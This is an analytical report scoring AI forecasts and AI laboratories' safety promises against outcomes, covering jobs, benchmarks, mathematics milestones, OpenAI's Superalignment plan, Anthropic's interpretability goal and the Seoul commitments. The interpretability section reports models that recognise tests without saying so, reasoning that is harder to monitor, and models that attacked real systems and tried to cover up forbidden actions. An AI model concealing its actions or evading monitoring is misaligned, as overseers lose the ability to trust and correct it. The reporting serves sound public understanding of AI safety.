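In May 2026 Altman told an interviewer that he had been "pretty wrong" to expect AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*). He explained that people care about dealing with people. He had tried letting AI answer his own messages, then gone back to writing them himself. He added that the risk had been worth raising and might still materialise.

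Amodei offered a different explanation. If AI does 90% of a job, he argued, people spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out demand:

workers needed = D × (1 − a)

Here D is how many times the demand for the work has grown, and a is the share of the work that AI does. When a is 0.9, employment holds steady only if demand grows tenfold. If demand doubles, employment falls by 80%. Economists have seen demand rise in this way when a product gets cheaper, and Rogelberg cites call centres and radiology as fields where employment has held up or grown despite AI. But Amodei's reply doesn't show that the same will happen in other jobs.

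The data up to May 2026 favour the milder view. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long people in jobs exposed to AI stayed unemployed. By then, technology companies had announced more than 115,000 layoffs in 2026, close to the 124,000 for all of 2025, and some, including Meta, Amazon and Snap, blamed AI. But companies that want to cut staff anyway have a reason to blame AI.

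Both laboratories were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations of about a trillion dollars each, when their leaders changed their tone. Rogelberg's headline links the change in tone to the share sales. That may be unfair, since the evidence had also moved toward the new statements. Amodei's original range runs until 2030, and agents became useful at OpenAI only in 2026, so a forecast that looks wrong now could still come true.

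### Do promises about capabilities come true more often?

In telecom and self-driving cars, engineers seem to have predicted what a technology could do better than what people would do with it. The ten AI statements at first seem to fit this pattern. Two are still open, and five of the other eight concern what AI can do. Three of those five came true, if we accept OpenAI's own verdict on its intern, and Musk's two did not. The other three concern effects outside the laboratory: Altman on agents and companies, Amodei on code, and OpenAI's revenue. Only the revenue forecast came true, and it was easy to make eight weeks before the deadline.

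Three out of five against one out of three is almost no evidence. Suppose that the four successes had fallen among the eight statements at random. The chance that at least three of them would land among the five capability statements is

(30 + 5) ÷ 70 = 50%

Of the 70 ways to place four successes among eight statements, 35 put at least three among the capability statements, so chance alone would do this half the time. Leaving out Musk makes the record three out of three for capability statements against one out of three for the others, which chance would still produce one time in five. Leaving him out would also mean removing the worst forecaster after seeing the results.

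The classification is also debatable, because Amodei's forecast about code could count as a capability forecast. Each group would then have a success rate of exactly half. Two of the successes overlap, since the same mathematical work fulfilled both the "novel insights" and "very small discoveries" forecasts.

Whether a promise is met may depend more on its wording than on its subject. Altman's forecast of novel insights required only that one system succeed somewhere, so a model that solves one hard problem in eleven meets it. Amodei's forecasts about 90% of code and half of entry-level jobs required AI to take over a large part of a field, including the work it does badly and the firms that are slow to adopt it. Musk's required AI to win at everything. A forecast like Altman's is met when someone demonstrates the capability, while one like Amodei's has to wait for wide use, the same distinction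 made for Honda's car. Ten statements are too few to establish this pattern either, though it fits 5G's one-millisecond radio link and Waymo's taxis.

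## Outside forecasts of AI: too early and too late

Governments, academics and professional forecasters have also predicted when AI capabilities would arrive. They usually have less to sell than the heads of AI laboratories, who have a reason to be optimistic because they are forecasting their own products. Yet some of these outside forecasts were decades too early and others decades too late, which suggests that commercial interest is not the main cause of error.

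### The Fifth Generation and the radiologists

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year programme to build machines that could reason. Its planners wanted computers that would hold a conversation, use large stores of knowledge to answer questions and translate between languages with about 90% accuracy. They chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them.

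The project cost roughly $400 million. By 1992 its engineers had built parallel computers that performed more than 100 million logical steps a second, at the low end of their target. But the machines could not converse or translate as planned, and ordinary workstations had become fast enough to make the special hardware unattractive. The ministry offered the software free, but few people wanted it. Conversation with a computer became ordinary only with ChatGPT in November 2022, 40 years after the project began instead of the planned ten, a delay ratio of 4. That ability came from training on text, and logic programming contributed almost nothing.

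Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, made the best-known early forecast about jobs. In late 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He added that it might take ten, and both deadlines have now passed.

Software has matched radiologists on some narrow tasks, such as spotting a particular disease on a particular kind of scan, and US regulators have cleared hundreds of such products. Yet American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, more than 1,200. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and decide which scan to order, and cheaper reading of scans may have increased demand for scans. A student who chose radiology in 2016 despite Hinton's forecast would have qualified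 during a shortage of radiologists. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, having meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Neither forecast came from a fully disinterested party. The ministry had a budget to justify, and Hinton worked part-time at Google.

### Competition mathematics

The best-documented forecasts that predicted AI progress later than it happened concern mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on four benchmarks each June until 2025. His group had built one of them, MATH, from school competition problems. The forecasters used the platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the first year's results.

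| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9%, and the forecasters did not expect 50% until 2025. The score reached 50% in about 10 months instead of 46, a delay ratio of 0.2. Steinhardt had thought the 2025 forecast was surprisingly high. He also paid Samotsvety, a second group with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 score. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be higher than 50.3%.

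The size of the first-year miss was partly luck. Google published the 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the date the forecasts were for. If it had published a day later, the best score on that date would still have been about 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have looked slightly optimistic.

Forecasters then adjusted their predictions. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, a little below the middle of the range Steinhardt had predicted a year earlier. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranked his forecasts level with those of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and ahead of those of AI experts and generalists. This was a self-assessment, though he had published his reasoning in advance.

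The generalists were "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions have since been resolved. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%.

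| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These four misses are closer to one large error than to four independent ones, because better language models caused them all. The same people were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected clean hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times the amount actually captured.

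Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers themselves have answered similar questions since 2016. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences about when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. Later rounds drew 738 responses in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results.

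The table compares some of the milestones with what happened.

| Milestone | Survey | Years allowed | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 3.6 | Reached in 2019 | 0.9 |
| Write simple Python programs from a specification | 2016 | 8.2 | Reached in 2021 | 0.6 |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2016 | 9.6 | Reached around the end of 2022 | 0.7 |
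| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 5.6 | Missed, with robots still slower in 2024 | At least 1.5 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | 33.8 | Reached in late 2025 | 0.3 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2016 | 43.4 | Largely reached in October 2026 | 0.2 |
| The same | 2023 | 22 | Largely reached in October 2026 | 0.1 |
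| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics unaided | 2023 | 27 | Reached by October 2026 | 0.1 |

AI has also reached the survey's milestones for transcribing speech, reading text aloud, translating as well as a fluent amateur, and answering factual questions that a web search can settle. The entry on journal theorems is qualified with "largely" because the survey's milestone also required the AI to come up with the theorems, and OpenAI's model mostly worked on problems that people gave it.

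The 2016 survey answers held up well on language and games. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023) gave the near-term answers a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), a little better than always answering 50%. The score was 0.19 before the grader changed his mind about two milestones. He was writing for AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, and described his judgements as somewhat subjective.

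The 2022 survey's forecasts were worse than those from 2016. Alexander (2023), in *Through a glass darkly*, found that respondents often gave future dates for things AI could already do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that, a few months before ChatGPT came out, they thought AI was years away from writing a good history essay. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compared 18 milestones across the surveys and found that researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of them than researchers had in 2016.

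The surveys' most quoted figure is the year by which respondents give machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The figure depends heavily on how the question is worded, so it is weak evidence for any particular decade. In 2023, respondents who named a year for a given probability put that point 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Respondents asked about all occupations instead of all tasks gave 2116.

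### Four recent scorecards

Newer forecasts have shorter deadlines, and some forecasters publish checks of their own predictions. The State of AI Report has made predictions for the coming year since 2018. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might reach superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the scenario's first months. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, made ten predictions for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), and checked them on 13 August.

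| Forecast | Who graded it | Number graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, 2018 to 2025 | Its own writers | 69 | 33 hits, 13 partial, 23 misses |
| *Situational Awareness*, after two years | A reviewer who runs a scorecard website | 8 | 3 on track, 1 wrong, 2 open, 2 too early to grade |
| "AI 2027", events of 2025 | Its own writers | 15 with numbers | About 65% of the predicted pace |
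| Cotra, 2026 | Cotra, helped by two AI models | 10 | 2 clearly met, 2 arguably met, 1 unclear, 5 not yet |

The State of AI Report's hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Its rules are fairly strict, because each prediction has a one-year deadline and the writers never edit the wording. The writers say their misses were mostly about timing, and some of the predicted events happened after the deadline. In 2018, for example, they expected access to Asian chip makers to become part of the US-China trade war within a year, and this had happened by 2022. In an analysis of the earlier forecasts, those about research scored 63% and those about investment scored 38%, but there were only four investment forecasts.

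"On track" is an easier rating to earn than a hit, because a forecast can get it before its deadline. The reviewer of *Situational Awareness* gave that rating to its forecasts of model ability, the growth of computing power and investment, which ran ahead of the essay. The clear miss was the claim that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. By mid-2026 they were three to six months behind the best closed ones. A more lenient grader could say that the best models are still closed, as Aschenbrenner expected. Revenue also fell short of the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched, with even the most generous count at about $60 billion in March 2026. It was too early to judge his AGI forecast. Aschenbrenner has since started an investment fund based on his view of AI, so he too now has a financial interest in promoting it.

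A pace of 65% means that events take about one and a half times as long as the scenario allowed (1 ÷ 0.65). The graders averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average would have given 75%. Coding benchmarks were behind the scenario, which had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against the scenario's $18 billion. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check in autumn 2025, put reality only about one month behind. The scenario was also never a plain forecast, since it ran faster than its writers' stated median expectation.

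Cotra gave each of her five easier tasks an 80% chance of being done by the end of 2026 and each of the five harder ones 20%. That implies

5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5

successes by 31 December. She counted about four with 40% of the period left, so progress was somewhat faster than she had expected, and her own estimate was 30 to 50%. Mathematics was furthest ahead. Several systems achieved perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, including on the hardest problem. She was unsure about her harder mathematics task, a paper fit for a top journal, because AI systems had found proofs but might not explain them well enough. OpenAI's October manuscripts probably remove most of that doubt. No AI had organised a wedding, and her two AI assistants disagreed about whether one had organised a child's birthday party.

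### Which way the errors went

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people answered several types of question with the same deadline, so the results can be compared across types. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were more optimistic than most researchers.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
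|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

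Forecasts of benchmark scores were much too low in 2021 and 2022, and since then they have missed in both directions by smaller amounts. In mathematics, nearly every forecast from outside the laboratories predicted progress later than it happened, with the 2025 FrontierMath forecast the main exception.

Forecasts about jobs have been too early so far, though Hinton's is the only one here whose deadline has passed. Forecasts of adoption had few errors, and those were also mostly too early, as with the Fifth Generation's talking computers and the public concern that Epoch's respondents expected. Forecasts about robots were too early as well, and laundry folding was the clearest case in the 2016 survey of a skill that arrived later than forecast. Revenue forecasts erred in both directions. The one-year forecast for 2025 was too low by almost half, because revenue grew nearly fivefold while many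 respondents assumed it would double or triple. Aschenbrenner's forecast was too high.

The pattern by horizon is harder to interpret. Forecasts of 20 years or more gave dates that were far too late, with delay ratios between 0.1 and 0.3, while scenarios with deadlines of a few years gave dates that were too early. But part of this contrast comes from when the forecasts were graded. A forecast made in 2016 for 43 years ahead can so far only have come true early or remain open, and its delay ratio today could be at most 0.24. Long forecasts that are too optimistic can't be proven wrong for decades. Horizons of about one to three years avoid most of this problem, and at those horizons forecasts for benchmarks and mathematics erred mostly by being too late.

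## Safeguards that AI laboratories promised

AI reached several mathematics milestones decades before researchers expected. That does no harm in a mathematics contest, but some capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, need a safeguard ready before they arrive. Laboratories publish dated goals for safeguards too, and the risk depends on which date comes first:

unprotected period = date the safeguard works − date the capability arrives

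A negative result means there is time to spare. A safeguard can arrive when promised and still be too late if the capability arrives earlier than expected.

| Promise | Kind | Due | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023: solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Target | July 2027 | Early demonstrations only, and the team broke up in 2024 |
| OpenAI, July 2023: devote 20% of its computing power to the problem | Commitment | July 2027 | The team got far less |
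| Anthropic, April 2025: detect most model problems by reading models' internal workings | Target | 2027 | Demonstrated and in use at Anthropic, but not yet reliable |
| 16 companies, May 2024: publish a safety framework | Commitment | February 2025 | Ten had published by December 2025 |

### OpenAI's four-year plan

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Developers do this partly by having people judge a model's answers, which stops working once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI therefore planned to build an AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the remaining work. AI systems would help people judge other AI systems, automated searches would look for bad behaviour, and the team would train misaligned models to check that its tests caught them.

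In the announcement, OpenAI set a target of solving the core technical problems within four years, though it warned that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". It also committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, spread over the four years. A footnote gave a rough test for meeting the target. A solution would have to come with evidence that convinced machine-learning and safety researchers, so OpenAI could not simply declare success.

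OpenAI believed that superintelligence could arrive "this decade". If that means the end of 2029, the plan left a margin of two and a half years. A delay ratio of 1.6 would use up that margin. Google's driverless taxis had that ratio, which was the best record among the self-driving companies.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups, saying this would integrate their work more deeply into its research. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that products had taken priority over safety.

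Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got its share from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One of the six said nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

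If OpenAI meant to leave most of the computing power until the fourth year, the small share by May 2024 did not yet break the promise. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count work done elsewhere in the company. But a commitment that OpenAI could meet for three years with 1% would constrain it very little, and few readers of the announcement would have understood it that way. The percentage also applied to a fixed amount, the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would be only about 0.6% of the total three years later.

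OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing power it put toward its 20% pledge. Anthropic has since proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that laboratories report how they allocate computing power. Outsiders could have checked the pledge against such figures.

The scientific target reached the demonstrated stage in a small way in December 2023, when the team showed that a weak model could train a much stronger one and bring out a good part of the stronger model's ability. OpenAI now pursues the automated researcher at the centre of the plan through its general research programme, and aims to have one by March 2028. That is eight months after the alignment deadline it set in 2023, so even if the automated researcher arrives on time, it will be too late to help OpenAI meet that deadline.

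### Interpretability by 2027

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model between the question and the answer. It matters for safety because a model might behave well in a test only because it has recognised the test, and its answers alone would not reveal this.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei gave Anthropic's goal as "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would bet strongly that a dependable "MRI for AI", able to diagnose faults in even very advanced models, would arrive within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By these forecasts, the full scan could arrive three to nine years after the systems it was needed for. The 2027 target was a way to narrow that gap, possibly with a less complete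 tool.

Interpretability was a young science. Individual neurons, the computing units of a model, mostly respond to a jumble of unrelated things. Researchers had learned to find combinations of neurons that each match one recognisable concept, and Anthropic had identified about 30 million of these in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so Anthropic had found perhaps 3%. In one exercise, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with interpretability tools.

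Amodei did not explain how to test for "reliably" or "most", but researchers could plant faults and count how many a tool catches. If a tool catches only half of all faults, its chance of catching five out of five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so five catches in a row would be decent evidence that it detects most faults. Showing that it detects 99% would take about 300 in a row. Choosing the faults is harder, because one that a researcher thought of planting may be easier to find than one that emerged in training.

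On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work. The team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. That aim had proved difficult, and the team also had more urgent work. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking".

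Another reason was that an easier safeguard was weakening. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and a monitor can read it. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic may still reach the 2027 goal, because a tool can detect problems without explaining the whole model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the most promising approach. One copy of a model is trained to turn the numbers inside the model into a written description, and a second copy is trained to rebuild the numbers from that description. Both copies score better the closer the rebuilt numbers are to the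 originals. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Because the training does not directly reward true descriptions, the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods.

Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in its production systems, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence, and the goal required reliability. If "by 2027" means before the year begins, Anthropic has 26 days left and will almost certainly miss the goal. If it means by the end of 2027, the company has almost 13 months.

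Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems whose solutions it could test, as it reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Both teams work for companies that need safety tools soon, so their choice doesn't prove that models can't be fully understood.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that understanding the inside of neural networks may be much closer than people thought. He estimated that a 2023-style approach to reading neurons had left him counting only 1.7% as understandable, while about 90% of the neuron responses in a newer open model had one main job. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Knowing what each neuron responds to is still some way from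 knowing whether the model will deceive anyone.

### The Seoul pledge

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks from their models. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set the deadline as the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This was a commitment in the full sense, because companies could publish a framework without a scientific breakthrough. The list of signatories later grew to 20, according to the UK government's page for the commitments.

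In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, a few weeks after the Paris summit, and still counted 12 in December. They came from ten of the 16 original signatories (63%) and two of the four companies that joined later.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. All six missed the deadline set for the Paris summit. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. A lenient count that included both would raise the original group's score to 75%.

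Some companies had to do little to meet the Seoul pledge. Anthropic had published the first version of its framework in September 2023, eight months before the pledge. In January 2026 a California law began to require such documents from the largest developers, so any framework published since then may have been prompted more by the law than by the pledge.

AI laboratories have revised the safeguards they promised. In the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), a major rewrite, separates recommendations for the whole industry from what the company will do itself, and has an appendix on competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stopped alone, less careful rivals would set the pace. OpenAI had made a similar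 change in April 2025, allowing itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic now had almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model. Anthropic's argument has some force, since a pause may not make anyone safer if it only changes which company builds a dangerous system first. But a safeguard that applies only when rivals adopt it too is weaker than the one Anthropic first promised. The company also revises the policy often, and issued *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) less than five months after version 3.0.

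### Anthropic's dated goals

The rewrite also created a safety roadmap, which is unusually easy to score because Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists past goals with their dates and results, and often how confident the company had been of meeting them.

| Goal | Set | Due | Result | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for ways around its weapons safeguards | 19 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October | 0.7 |
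| Report on keeping customer data | 19 February | 1 April | Met on 29 March | 0.9 |
| Choose long-term security projects | 19 February | 1 April | Met by 2 April | 1.0 |
| Policy proposals for governments | 19 February | 1 July | Met by 8 July | 1.1 |
| Prototype to verify which model produced an output | 2 April | 30 September | Met | 1.0 |
| Study of working under extreme security | 2 April | 15 May | Broadly met on 30 September | 4.2 |
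| Systematic checks that Claude follows its published principles | 19 February | 1 October | Partly met, then retired on 19 October | None |

Anthropic postponed the extreme-security study to put more staff on general security improvements. It retired the last goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals work best. Interpretability evidence had become a regular part of its model assessments, as planned, but Anthropic had tested its safety arguments less thoroughly than intended. One check on training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely.

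This is a good record, though Anthropic both chose and graded the goals. The goals were also short-term, and most depended more on staff time than on discoveries. In the May 2026 version of the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considered it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. Its broad security upgrade, however, was not due until 1 July 2027. If the capability arrives in early 2027, the upgrade will come months after it, even if Anthropic meets its deadline.

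### Safeguards and capabilities compared

The laboratories' capability statements that came true had delay ratios from about 0.4 for mathematical discoveries to 1.4 for useful agents. Of the three safeguard cases, only the Seoul commitments allow a similar comparison. Ten of the original signatories published safety frameworks, with ratios of about 1 or less. The other six had not published by December 2025, which put their ratios at 2.1 or more.

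Neither research target is due yet, but both lost some of their original support early. OpenAI broke up its team about a fifth of the way through the four years. Anthropic announced a new direction for its interpretability team about 60% of the way from Amodei's essay to the end of 2027. By contrast, OpenAI kept its research intern goal to the end.

Safeguards may be harder to deliver on time because each new model is harder to supervise than the last, whereas a mathematical conjecture stays the same as models improve. Safety research also has fewer immediate rewards. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily because agents save them time today, but the alignment team needed computing power for a problem that might not arise for years.

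AI progress can also speed up work on safeguards. Anthropic's automated search for ways around its weapons safeguards took one or two days, while outside testers had taken weeks or months. The automated search matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. It is unclear whether such gains will keep up with the growing difficulty, and Amodei's recent call to slow the pace of frontier AI suggests he does not assume they will.

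Three cases are too few to show that safeguards are delayed more than capabilities. They involve different kinds of promise, and OpenAI's is well known largely because it went badly, like the failed self-driving predictions that journalists collect. Anthropic's list of goals is evidence against the pattern, but it covers one company for less than a year. A simpler explanation, that companies deliver documents and short projects more reliably than they solve open scientific problems, fits the cases at least as well.

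## Does the past record justify discounting the laboratories' claims?

Remote surgery over 5G is still rare, Nissan never sold its driverless cars, and OpenAI's alignment team broke up within a year. Sceptics turn cases like these into a general argument about AI:

1. Industries with money at stake have promised more, and sooner, than arrived.
2. AI laboratories' statements about their future systems are the same kind of statement.
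3. So listeners should discount them.

Discounting a claim means giving it a lower probability than the speaker does, which is milder than dismissing it. Even if both premises are true, they don't determine how large the discount should be.

### Did industries promise too much?

Google, Ford, Tesla and others missed the dates in all eight of their dated self-driving promises, as most listeners would have understood those promises. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that older predictions also often failed. Fewer than half of the predictions Americans made had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The ten AI statements hinted at the same pattern but were too few to establish it.

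One objection is that the failure rate depends on who compiles the list. *Why Most Tech Predictions Fail in the Same 4 Ways*, one writer's audit of 214 dated predictions by analysts, founders, investors and business publications, found that 87% had failed. Tech.co's *Study: 73% of Smart Tech Predictions Are Now Reality* reported that 73% came true in a sample that included contactless payments and cloud storage. An audit about why predictions fail will tend to contain failures, just as a sample built around familiar technologies will tend to contain successes.

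Some forecasts were also too low, even when they came from people with a reason to aim high. Mobile traffic in 2020 was nearly five times what the 3G industry's own association had forecast. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) found the same error in recent forecasts of AI hardware. A model from June 2023 put the market for AI computing chips at $125 billion in 2027. Nvidia's data centre business took in $75.2 billion in a single quarter of early 2026, although that figure also includes networking equipment and complete systems. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic admits in its IPO prospectus that it underestimated how much computing power it would need.

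Bajarin, an industry analyst, found the opposite error in forecasts of how widely companies would use AI. In one survey, chief technology officers expected nearly universal use by the end of 2024. In surveys of chief information officers, 30% had AI in production that year and 39% in 2025. In another 2024 survey, 52% of respondents had at least one use of AI running, but only 10% had AI in production at scale.

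Forecasters with a stake in a technology have usually predicted finished products, and what people would do with them, too early. Their forecasts of quantities such as traffic and computing power have not been consistently too early, and OpenAI underestimated what AI would do in mathematics.

### How promises raise money

Sceptics usually explain early promises as a way to raise money. Sociologists of expectations, who study how people use claims about the future, treat a promise as both a prediction and a way to attract investors, staff and political support to a product that does not exist yet. The Expectations Network, which researchers in the field set up in 2002, holds that new fields often rely on visionary claims and that the early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the outcome.

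Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives about xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in people. In the early 1990s one British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. By the time of the interviews, many of the people involved found the old enthusiasm naive. Brown and Michael attribute that enthusiasm partly to incentives. Founders benefit as soon as a promise raises the share price, while the harm from failure comes later and usually falls on investors, patients and governments, so little stops founders from exaggerating.

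Brown and Michael also use the idea of a "certainty trough", in which the people most confident in a result are those who use it without having produced it. Researchers who produce the result are less sure because they know its weaknesses, and outsiders who oppose the work doubt it too. A scientist who is raising money joins the confident group, and can go back to being cautious in the laboratory.

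This account partly fits the AI companies. Musk, who runs and funds his companies, promised superintelligence "for sure", while OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that his own dates might be quite wrong. But Altman, who raises OpenAI's money, was just as cautious about the research intern.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies this kind of sociology to AI. It describes "deep hype" as a promise so large, and set so far in an undefined future, that nobody can check it now, so it can keep attracting investment for years. The description fits talk of AGI, which has no agreed test. It fits most of the ten laboratory statements less well, because their deadlines were usually within two years. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how much money any promise raised.

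### Money in self-driving cars and AI

Investors in self-driving cars paid ahead of results, betting about $100 billion by 2022, according to a McKinsey estimate in a news feature quoted by Hot Air (2022). Cruise's valuation fell from $30 billion in 2021 to $21 billion in 2022, when GM bought out the investor SoftBank, and Aurora lost over 85% of its market value between 2021 and 2022, according to The Daily Upside. In the survey for McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, industry leaders' estimates of the investment needed before a first commercial launch were 30% to 100% higher than in 2021.

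AI laboratories have raised much more. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than that estimate of all investment in self-driving cars by 2022. In the same quarter, Anthropic raised $30 billion and xAI $20 billion, and AI companies received about 80% of the world's venture capital, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in May. Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together received 43% of all venture funding worldwide in the first half of the year.

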